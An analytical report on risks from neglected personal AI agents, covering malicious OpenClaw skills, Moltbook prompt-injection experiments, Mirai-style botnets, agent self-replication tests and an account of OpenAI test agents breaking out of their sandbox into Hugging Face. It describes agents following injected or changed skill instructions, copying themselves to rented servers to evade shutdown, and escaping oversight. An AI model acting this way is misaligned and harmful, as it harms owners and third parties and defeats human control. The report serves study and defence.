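Criminals have used skills more than any other route. A skill is mostly text, which the agent follows with all of its owner's permissions. According to Fortune (2026), someone uploaded 14 fake skills to ClawHub within a few days around the end of January. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that stole data from Macs.

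By August, some criminals had started copying existing skills and adding code to steal passwords only later, according to research by the security company Zenity Labs described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because one person can download a skill many times and some people may have downloaded it before the harmful code was added.

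A security company called AIR had tested much the same weakness in June with a harmless skill. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the test from the records it left on GitHub. AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it. The skill sent agents to a web address for further instructions. Reviewers found harmless content at that address, which AIR then changed. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. The 26,000 is AIR's own figure, and AIR sells security products, but the weakness would exist even if the number were lower. An owner who had read every word of the skill on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong. Moltbook's heartbeat file worked the same way by design, since agents fetched it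 again on each visit.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's frequently quoted finding that 26 percent of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. That would be about 8,000 skills that an attacker might be able to exploit, most of them presumably vulnerable because their developers were careless.

### A thousand agents follow a link

Zenity Labs also tested whether posts on Moltbook could steer other people's agents, as described in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Its researchers first practised on their own agents, which ran on several leading models. They saved a copy of Moltbook's feed, swapped in a post of their own and watched what the agents did. The agents mostly ignored crude injected commands and skipped or downvoted pushy posts. They responded better to stories that ended in a question and to posts about agents' own settings.

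The researchers then wrote posts about an invented project, an "agent mesh", each with a link to a harmless page that recorded visits. A post dropped out of view within ten minutes, so an agent that woke every thirty minutes had at most a one-in-three chance of seeing it. Zenity Labs got around this by running many accounts that automatically published variations and voted for one another's posts. In less than a week the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, 468 of them in the United States. Some other agents published their own versions of the posts.

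Zenity Labs treats each address as one agent, which is only approximately right. Two agents in one house can share an address, one agent can change address, and people could also read Moltbook and follow its links.

The experiment is good evidence that strangers can easily get agents' attention. It is weaker evidence of hijacking, because opening a link in an interesting post is part of what an agent on a social network is supposed to do. To hijack an agent, an attacker would also need it to obey instructions on the linked page. Zenity Labs stopped before that step for ethical reasons, and its practice runs suggest that many agents would have refused a blunt command. In February, a researcher at the security company Tenable tried to get agents on Moltbook to run a command and had minimal success, but thought a determined attacker would do better.

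### What criminals are known to have done

Oasis, Cyera, AIR and Zenity Labs showed what an attacker could do, without intending to do damage. Apart from the malicious skills, there is little public evidence of crime against personal agents.

TechIntelPro reports that the security company Intruder saw attackers use exposed control pages to steal credentials and make agents take actions their owners hadn't authorised, but doesn't say how many victims there were. SecurityScorecard found that some exposed agents shared addresses or hosting with infrastructure that analysts had linked to state-backed hacking groups, but calls this overlap "an intelligence signal, not proof of direct operation".

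The one clear criminal case of prompt injection is the attack on the coding tool Cline, and the agent in that case belonged to a company. On Moltbook, 10a Labs classed about 3,400 posts as malicious, but nobody has shown how many agents fell for these attempts.

Some crimes will have gone unrecorded. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes an OpenClaw user who complained that there was no audit log, so "you won't know what happened" after something went wrong. A victim may also never connect an emptied account to a skill installed months earlier.

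### Whose agent it is after a hijacking

A hijacked agent is not rogue, because somebody directs it. The owner can still unplug the machine but may see no reason to, because the agent can go on sending the morning news summary while it forwards the owner's mail to a stranger.

Many thefts require only brief control of the agent. A skill can copy the owner's passwords in moments, and the thief can then log in as the owner from anywhere, even after the agent is switched off.

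A hijacked agent comes closest to being rogue when the attacker abandons it but leaves instructions in its memory. If, for illustration, attackers had hijacked one in a hundred of the 18,300 out-of-date agents visible in February and later abandoned a tenth of those, about 18 would have kept following instructions from attackers who no longer controlled them. Their owners could still have switched them off, so they would not have met the full definition of rogue. Attackers who want money or information also have a reason to keep control. Hijacking therefore adds little to the expected number of rogue agents, whatever other harm it does.

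### Whether seizure is worse than an agent's own mistakes

An outsider who takes over a personal agent could do more harm to its owner and the people they know than the agents did in the incidents involving Yue, Andrew and Boyd. Those agents made mistakes while working on a task, whereas a thief with the same access would look for whatever was most valuable. One security flaw can also expose thousands of agents at once, while separate agents are unlikely to make mistakes at the same time unless they share a model or an instruction file.

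But neglect is only partly to blame for this. Someone has to install a malicious skill or open a malicious link, and an owner who has forgotten the agent does neither. A forgotten agent is most at risk from an old flaw in an exposed control page, from a skill whose instructions change after installation, and from the messages it reads on its heartbeat. AIR's test showed that careful owners would hardly do better against skills that change this way.

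OpenClaw's defenders can also point to improvements. The maintainers have fixed serious flaws quickly, and Akhond and colleagues found that they had closed 137 of 180 concrete security issues on GitHub. The current version requires a login, which older ones may not have, and slows repeated wrong guesses from the same computer. Since February, ClawHub has scanned skills for malware and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. That month, a SecurityScorecard researcher remarked that the number of exposed agents was rising, whereas scans for a known flaw usually show a decline. Censys' count of exposed agents then fell from 63,000 in March to about 54,000 by July.

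These figures show fewer exposed agents and more fixes, but nobody seems to have published a count of agents that still lack the February or April patches. Akhond and colleagues also conclude that owners are often making up for weak built-in safeguards, which a neglectful owner won't do. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told 404 Media that agents could become much safer but that "there will always be a tradeoff between capability and risk".

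Updating also doesn't undo a break-in. According to OpenClaw's Docker guide, the agent's settings and workspace survive when the owner replaces the container with a newer one, so anything an attacker wrote into those files survives too. Stolen passwords keep working until the owner changes them, and Cyera and SecurityScorecard tell owners to do so after patching. An owner who updates without reading why the update was urgent would probably leave the attacker's text in place and the stolen passwords unchanged.

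## What insecure home devices show about neglected machines

Home cameras, video recorders and routers had a similar problem ten years before OpenClaw. People connected them to the internet, left the factory password in place and stopped thinking about them. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices and used them to knock websites offline. Researchers measured Mirai closely, so it is good evidence of what can happen to many machines that have owners but get no attention.

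### How Mirai spread

Mirai built a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that attackers can command together. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked it for seven months by watching 4.7 million internet addresses for unsolicited traffic. Mirai's traffic had a distinctive mark, so they could estimate every hour how many devices were infected. It spread in four steps:

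1. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins through an old service called Telnet.
2. When a machine answered, the device tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings, such as "admin" or "123456".
3. If a pair worked, the device reported it to the attacker's server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.
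4. The newly infected device started looking for others while it waited for orders.

If all 62 pairs were equally likely to be tried, a device with a listed password had about a one in six chance (10/62) of infection each time an infected device tried to log in. That was enough, because another infected device would soon try again.

Mirai started scanning from a single address on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. By September it had between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

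The attackers used these devices to send targets more traffic than the targets could handle. On 21 September 2016, a flood of 623 gigabits per second hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. If 200,000 devices had sent equal shares of it, each would have sent about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition film stream usually needs. A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming services, and that the other sites were affected because they also used Dyn. They counted 15,194 attacks in five months.

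### Why owners did nothing

A camera or router infected with Mirai mostly kept working. The malware closed some of the device's remote-access services, but few owners would have noticed that or suspected an attack. Strangers suffered the damage, so owners had little reason to investigate.

Nobody told most owners of insecure home devices about the problem. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that nothing public shows who owns a home device and that there is no established way to contact the owner. Even an owner who learned of the problem might not have had a simple way to fix it.

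Some internet providers warned their customers. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European provider that could tell which household had an infected device, but not which device it was. About a third of the customers whose connection it restricted said they had run an antivirus program on their computer, which does not remove malware from an infected camera.

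### What reduced the number of infected devices

Çetin and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with this provider's customers. The provider restricted some infected customers to 41 approved websites and showed them a page explaining the problem. It sent others only an email, and told a third group nothing for two weeks. Business customers, who were not randomly assigned, also got no warning.

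| Customers | Number | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and told why | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, not told | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Emails made no measurable difference. Only half of the emailed customers the researchers interviewed remembered getting one. Restricting the connection worked better, probably because it gave the owner a problem too. The estimated gain was 18 percentage points, but the groups were small, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

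Most infections disappeared without anyone warning the customer, partly because Mirai usually didn't survive a restart. Infections lasted longer among business customers, probably because they restarted their devices less often. But restarting can't be the whole explanation, since most devices in laboratory tests caught Mirai again within an hour. Only 5 percent of the customers the researchers followed for another five months were infected again, and the researchers couldn't explain why so few were.

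Network operators also seem to have greatly reduced infections. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections fell by 98.5 percent at Telefónica Colombia, 90 percent at Vietnam's VNPT and 80 percent at Claro between September 2016 and February 2017. These three networks accounted for about 30 percent of the total decline. Such steep falls suggest that the operators took action, but the data don't show what they did. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers remotely after the November attack, which probably helped end the peak.

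Providers have weak incentives to do this work. About half of the restricted customers called the help desk, some couldn't work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays these costs, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

It is harder to say how much device makers contributed. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended random passwords, closed ports and automatic updates, but they measured infections, not the effect of these changes.

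### Larger botnets in 2026

Ten years after Mirai, the problem is larger. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly things like video recorders, webcams and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs's site. But estimates of the botnets' size vary widely. Akamai, a company that helped with the operation, put Aisuru and Kimwolf at between one and four million devices.

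Kimwolf could infect devices that a home router would normally protect. It exploited a flaw in residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections to strangers. The attackers could use a device that was already part of such a service, often a cheap TV box, to reach other devices in the same home. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reported that after the security company Synthient published the flaw in January, dozens of proxy services fixed their systems and Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces. Owners of the infected boxes didn't have to do anything for this to happen.

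Other criminals soon copied Kimwolf's method, according to Krebs on Security. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a new botnet built from Mirai's code, which has been public since 2016. In December, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that attackers still exploit a 13-year-old Linksys flaw.

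Neglect doesn't explain every botnet. The 1.3 million TV boxes in the title of Krebs's article were part of the XCPE botnet, and Google blamed their manufacturer, Videostrong, for installing the malicious software. Even an attentive buyer who chose a strong password would have received an infected box.

### Rules for device makers

Lawmakers have since put more of the responsibility on manufacturers. The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer smart devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the owner set one. This would have blocked Mirai's original method but not Kimwolf's, and it doesn't fix devices that people already owned.

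The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and, for a flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

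Products already on sale before December 2027 are generally exempt from the other duties unless the maker substantially changes them later, but the reporting duty covers them too. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty also continues after the maker stops supporting a product, while the duty to handle flaws ends. A maker could therefore have to report an attack on an old camera without having to repair it.

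The Act could also affect personal agents. Organisations that support open-source software must report these events to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, and OpenClaw's foundation might be such an organisation. But the duty concerns security, and as far as anyone knows nobody had broken into the agent MJ Rathbun, so its attack on Scott Shambaugh would probably not have qualified.

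### Where the comparison with personal agents holds

Personal agents resemble these devices in three ways. Owners leave them running without watching them, strangers can be harmed, and fixes reach many installations slowly or not at all. Like Mirai's victims, Shambaugh couldn't find the owner of the machine that attacked him.

Persistent agents, roughly estimated at 400,000, also outnumber the devices Mirai usually controlled, though not all of the agents are neglected. Mirai's devices were easier to take over, because one list of passwords worked on many thousands of them. That method would fail against OpenClaw, whose login tokens differ between installations, but a popular skill or an unpatched flaw can still expose many agents at once.

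Restarting a device usually removed Mirai, but an instruction planted in a personal agent's files survives a restart, so agents are harder to clean up in this respect. Agents that run around the clock are also more like the business customers' devices, which stayed infected longest.

### Bills and model providers

Owners have little reason to think about a camera once it works. An agent that uses a commercial model costs money every month, so its owner has a regular reminder that it exists. If the owner pays for each call rather than a fixed monthly fee, a sudden jump in activity also shows up on the bill.

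A model provider is better placed to deal with a misbehaving agent than an internet provider is to deal with an infected device. An internet provider can see that a home has a problem but may not know which device is causing it, while a model provider knows which account made each call to the model and receives the text. It could pause that account until the owner responds, much as the internet provider in Çetin's experiment restricted infected households. This wouldn't work on an agent whose model runs on its owner's machine.

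Email warnings would probably work even less well with agents than they did with Mirai. An owner who has handed over their inbox might never see the warning, because the agent could archive it or reduce it to a line in a summary. If the provider paused the account, the owner would at least wonder why the morning news summary had stopped.

Model providers also have incentives not to intervene. They earn money from the calls they would be stopping, and they would have to handle complaints from customers whose agents had done nothing wrong. The experiment suggests that intervention works, but it doesn't show whether companies will choose to do it.

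### Actions that no attacker planned

A neglected camera does damage only after an attacker infects it, and each of the 15,194 Mirai attacks followed a command from a server that a person had set up. An agent can hurt someone without an attacker, because a model chooses its actions. Andrew's agent hurt someone this way, and Rathbun's probably did too.

The infected devices were not rogue by the definition used here, since attackers directed them and owners could unplug them. If the attackers had abandoned them, each device would have kept searching for others to infect until somebody restarted it, but it couldn't have infected them without the attackers' servers. An agent that can rent a server and copy itself there doesn't have that limitation.

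The devices are therefore good evidence for one part of the neglect view, that when many people leave machines unattended, someone is likely to find a use for them. Most owners won't respond to a polite warning, and companies in the middle can often fix more than the owners can. Rules also arrive slowly. The UK ban took effect more than seven years after Mirai's first attacks, and most of the EU's requirements will take effect more than eleven years after them. Regulation may reach agents sooner, because some of these rules already cover software.

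The history of home devices can't show how often a neglected agent would leave its owner's control without an intruder. Cameras can't try to do this, so the fact that millions of them never have is no reassurance about agents.

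## Whether an agent could keep running beyond its owner's control

Unlike a neglected camera, a personal agent with its owner's hosting login can rent a server. If the agent sets up a copy of itself there, switching off the owner's home computer won't stop the copy.

### Fifty kilobytes against a terabyte

The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words, and anyone can download the rest of the program. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Uploading the text files over a home connection at 10 megabits a second takes 0.04 seconds, while uploading the model takes more than nine days.

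But the agent can leave the model where it is, because the copy can call it over the internet just as the original does.

Suppose an owner tells her agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server before she goes to bed. The agent rents the server through her account, installs OpenClaw, copies its files there and starts the program. By morning, two agents with the same personality and memories are running. Nothing has gone wrong, since she asked for the copy and is paying for the server.

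Small changes would make this a problem. If she had asked for a website that never goes down, for example, the agent might have decided that the best way to watch it was to put a copy of itself on an always-on server, and she might have missed the message that mentioned the copy. The agent wouldn't need to want to survive to do this. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who discussed METR's 2026 report on agents inside AI companies, attributes the motive for grabbing extra computing power to training that rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find.

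Standing instructions make this worse because the copy inherits them. If the original's to-do list includes keeping a spare copy on another server, the spare will also have an instruction to keep one.

### What a copy needs in order to last

A copy needs a server, access to a model, money for both, and nobody who notices it and wants it gone.

| Need | How well agents manage it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
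| A server | Easily with the owner's hosting login, unreliably if the agent has to open its own account | The host closes the account |
| Access to a model | Easily with the owner's key or subscription | The provider or the owner cancels it |
| Money | A few experiments earned small sums, but there is little evidence of steady income | A payment fails |
| Nobody looking | This takes no skill if the owner is inattentive | Someone reads the bill or complains |

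The longest series of measurements comes from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without help, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models' success rate on 11 of these tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models did best at getting computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

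Air and colleagues cite a more generous score from the original RepliBench paper. With ten attempts at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tests. This is a lenient measure of ability, since an agent that succeeds only once in fifteen tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It may still be the right measure for a neglected agent, which can try again at every heartbeat as long as its failures use few resources and nobody sees them.

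The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is more cautious, describing models as unable to reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Models score high on RepliBench's tests of obtaining computing power, but those tests are simplified versions of the real task.

This disagreement matters less for a personal agent, because its owner has already passed the checks. An agent with her hosting account, her model subscription and a browser logged in to her payment service starts with what an agent without an owner would struggle to get. It also doesn't need to obtain a model's weights, a skill RepliBench tests separately. The scores therefore probably understate how well an agent could copy itself using only text files and its owner's accounts. They are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

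### Copies that carry their own model

If a copy of an agent calls a model hosted by someone else, the host can cut it off. Most of the 2026 research concerns copying that includes the model itself, which is harder to do but produces a copy that can't be cut off this way.

Air and colleagues told models to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. The Claude models couldn't copy their own weights, which Anthropic keeps private, so they installed Qwen, which anyone can download. A small version of Qwen installed itself in a third of its runs. In a longer test, it moved across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no help after the initial prompt.

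At a one-in-three success rate, a copy needs about three attempts on average to produce one successor. But these attempts were easy, because the researchers had built each server with a single simple weakness and no defences, and told the model where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly defended servers with the expensive graphics processors that such models need.

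That obstacle may be shrinking. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of copying themselves separately but made mistakes when doing them all in order. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence. A Reuters story reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

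They also expected such copies to spread slowly, doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days, one device would become about a thousand in a month. The Mirai botnet doubled about every 75 minutes in its first 20 hours. But its devices took orders from central servers that someone could find and seize, which a population of self-copying models would not have.

*Signals in the Noise*, from June 2026, still assumes that agents using publicly available techniques can't copy themselves without any human help. It bases this on the UK institute's 2025 results, which the newer experiments have made out of date, at least against weak targets.

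METR described the general danger in a 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, the analysis treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat from other dangers of AI. It isn't clear whether METR has since changed its view. Its 2026 report on rogue deployments covers agents hiding on a company's own computers rather than agents that rent their own servers.

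Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up a release. Each policy covers only the company's own models, but a personal agent can use a model from any developer.

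### Where someone could stop a copy

A company that rents out servers can shut down a copy of an agent within seconds of learning about it, but the copy is hard to notice. A copy that calls a model over the internet needs very little computing power, and to the host it looks like any other small program that calls a model. Hosts could look for servers that call model providers at regular intervals, but most of those servers would belong to customers who want them running.

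Model providers are better placed, because they receive the text of every call, including the personality file. If the copy uses the same key as the original, revoking that key stops both at once. Once an agent loses its only provider, it has no model to make decisions with, so it can't switch to another provider unless it arranged a substitute beforehand.

The growing use of cheap models weakens this control. In the month to early December 2026, eight of the ten models that OpenClaw used most through OpenRouter came from Chinese companies, and those eight accounted for 94 percent of the ten models' tokens. OpenAI's only model on the list accounted for 1.5 percent. Several of the Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights, as does NVIDIA, which has one model on the list. Any company with the hardware can then offer those models, so an agent cut off by one provider could use the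 same model through another. The list includes GLM 5.3, the successor to the model that completed the whole copying sequence in Anthropic's tests.

The OpenRouter figures suggest that many owners are now content with models from outside a small group of well-staffed companies. In early 2026 it was reasonable to hope that only those companies sold models good enough to keep an agent going for long, and that they would act as a checkpoint. The figures exaggerate the change because they leave out owners who connect a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. OpenRouter is also a checkpoint, since a single decision by the company could cut an agent off from all 504 models that OpenClaw agents used through it that month.

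Banks and card companies can stop an agent's payments, often without knowing that it exists. Cryptocurrency is harder to block. Qu and colleagues explain that whoever holds a wallet's key controls the money, that nobody can disable the wallet, and that some model resellers and hosts already accept such payments. A payment still needs someone to accept it, so efforts to block these payments would focus on those resellers and hosts.

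The makers of the agent software can do the least. OpenClaw's foundation can change future versions, but a forgotten copy may never install them, and the licence lets anyone keep using the old code. Somebody could use the known security holes in an unpatched copy to get in and shut it down, but in most countries breaking into a stranger's server is a crime, even when the purpose is to stop an agent.

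Any one of these companies could shut down a copy that runs on the owner's accounts. A copy that carried its own model and ran on hijacked devices would depend on none of them except the electricity and internet providers.

### Income, mistakes and cancelled cards

Sceptics can point out that agents earn little. Qu and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, cite a 2025 test in which one of the best agents completed only 2.5 percent of the real freelance projects it was given to a professional standard. Today's models would probably do better. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a cheap model continuously cost about a dollar an hour at the time, or $168 a week, which would have left about $32 for all other expenses.

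Staying switched on costs much less than working, though. Suppose a small server costs $5 a month and a cheap model charges 30 cents per million tokens. A copy that starts each of its 48 daily heartbeats in a fresh session of 5,000 tokens uses 7.2 million tokens a month, which costs $2.16. The total is about $7 a month, so $200 would keep the copy running for more than two years. If each heartbeat instead loads a full history of 100,000 tokens, the total rises to about $48 a month. An idle copy does little harm, but it could switch to a better model when one becomes available at the same price.

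Agents also make mistakes that build up. They work from their own earlier output, as Qu and colleagues explain, so a small early error can ruin everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 steps without an error.

This is a good argument that an agent couldn't run a business for a year, but a weaker one that it couldn't stay running that long. A copy that fails at a task runs again half an hour later and can retry. Only mistakes it can't recover from would end it, such as spending all its money, locking itself out of its server or ruining its own files. Agents do make such mistakes. One in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment wiped its own mail setup to keep a stranger's secret. Qu and colleagues add that agents can get worse at things they used to do well when they revise their own instructions.

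The most practical objection is that owners can cancel their cards. This would end most copies, since the owner would be paying for most of them. An expired card could also end a copy without the owner doing anything, although banks often pass the new number on to companies that bill regularly. But an owner who has forgotten a server may take a long time to question a $7 charge, and an owner who never knew about the copy might cancel the wrong thing.

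A copy may be unlikely to last a year even if each of its four needs is likely to be met. If each need has a 95 percent chance of being met each month, independently of the others, the copy has an 81 percent chance of lasting one month and about a 9 percent chance of lasting a year.

### Selection among copies

The 9 percent that remain after a year would tend to be copies whose files happened to make them cheap, quiet or useful to somebody, and any copies they made would inherit the same files. Hu and Fangting made this argument about income in their paper on abandoned agents, and it applies equally to anything else that helps a copy last. This could happen without the agents wanting to survive, just as some versions of a chain letter stay in circulation because people pass them on.

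Selection can also make an early decline in the number of copies misleading. For example, 1,000 copies might each last two months on average before somebody takes them down. Nearly all of them make a new copy once every four months, so their numbers shrink. But ten have slightly different files and make a new copy about every seven weeks, just often enough for their numbers to grow.

| | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
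|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copies | 990 | 49 | 2 |
| Faster copies | 10 | 33 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 82 | 112 |

The total falls by more than 90 percent in the first year and reaches its lowest point, about 68, in the sixteenth month. It then grows, slowly at first, but by about 9 percent a month by the end of the second year. Anyone counting only during the first year would wrongly conclude that the problem was solving itself.

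The example starts by assuming a thousand copies and a useful difference between them, but nobody has reported even one such copy in the wild. Most changes to an agent's files would make it less likely to last or make no difference, and many biological lineages die out despite natural selection. People would also respond to growing numbers by taking copies down faster. If the average copy lasted six weeks instead of eight, the faster line would shrink too. Acting early takes little effort because ten or twenty copies give selection few variants to work on.

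Experience with ordinary malware suggests that one round of takedowns may not be enough to stop an agent. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to get into computers, and by November it was spreading again. An abandoned agent would not have people to rebuild it, as Emotet did.

### No documented case

No public record seems to show a hobbyist's agent that kept running after its owner lost control of it. The agent MJ Rathbun ran for six more days after it attacked a matplotlib volunteer, but only because its owner let it. Some of the agents that disappeared from Moltbook after the January shutdown may have kept running at home, where their owners could still turn them off. A few projects have deliberately released agents, but those are not cases of neglect. In the self-copying experiments, the copies ran on the researchers'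 own machines.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none, since nobody would have a reason to report a copy that runs quietly. The first case will most likely be someone going through old card statements and finding a charge for a server that has been sending the same daily summary to an unread inbox for two years. That agent would not count as rogue, because its owner could shut it down by calling the bank to stop the payments.

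To keep running beyond its owner's control, a neglected agent would need its own money and a model that no single company could withdraw. Agents have earned small amounts of money, and in laboratories they have installed models on other machines. Doing both without help is harder, and an agent would have to do it before its owner's payment card stopped working. Today's agents might manage this if somebody told them to, but there is much less reason to think one would do it unprompted while managing an inbox.

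Hosting companies could check how many agents are already partway to running beyond their owners' control. They know which servers regularly call model providers, when each customer last logged in and whether the bills are still being paid. They could count the servers that have run an agent for six months without a customer login to find how many copies have already met every condition except paying for themselves.

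## What deliberate releases and AI companies' own agents have done

No neglected agent is known to have kept running after its owner lost control of it. That is reassuring only if the other possible sources of rogue agents have done worse. People have deliberately released agents in a few well-publicised experiments, all of which somebody could stop. AI companies' own agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and in some cases nobody noticed for months.

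### Agents released on purpose

Deliberate releases are hard to count because, although makers who want an audience announce their agents, those who want an agent to survive have good reason to keep it secret. Three public cases give an idea of the range.

ChaosGPT appeared in April 2023, when an anonymous person gave AutoGPT, an early agent program, five goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The person let it act without asking for permission and posted videos of the results. The agent searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapon ever tested, saved what it found and wrote about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined to help. Twitter suspended its account later that month. Because ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI's models, either its maker or OpenAI could have stopped it at any time.

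Truth Terminal, which the artist Andy Ayrey created in 2024, got further than ChaosGPT. It posted jokes and prophecies on the same site, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October it promoted a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created, and the currency's total value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. It also lasted much longer than ChaosGPT, because Ayrey approved its posts and looked after its money.

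Automaton, which a small company called Conway Research published in February 2026, is the most serious attempt of the three. The program creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its servers and model calls from it. It switches to cheaper models as the money runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. An automaton that does well can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a copy there.

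In Conway's design, though, the agents rent those servers from Conway and call models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Copying itself doesn't make an agent much more independent, because Conway could shut down all the copies at once. Conway also earns money from every automaton that keeps running, however it pays its bills.

It is unclear how long any automaton has supported itself. In April, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that any agent could do so for long. They also noted that no thorough test measures an agent's income and costs together. A maker can therefore announce what an agent earned without mentioning what it spent.

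ChaosGPT was a stunt and Truth Terminal was an art project. The one real attempt to build an agent that could operate without people was backed by a company that could shut it down. The earlier illustration assumed that people deliberately release ten agents a month that escape control. These cases don't support a number that high, although they wouldn't include a quiet, competent release.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

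The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began during a test of OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. They were not supposed to have internet access, but agents that were stuck on hard tasks got online and looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

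The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that OpenAI's security staff used to watch for intruders.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
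|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | One OpenAI team saw some of this, but the people who later ran the response didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Moved through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Caused an outage, then found new ways to communicate and get online | Staff rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
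| 10–12 July | Got into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and it made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI began shutting the tests down 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Its staff had noticed something was wrong at least three times before that. During that time OpenAI had alerts, logs and paid staff but not much supervision. The victim was the first to stop the agents, at least on its own machines.

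Afterwards OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the prototype model that had done most of the work. It now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The company calculates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that calculation afterwards, knowing what to look for.

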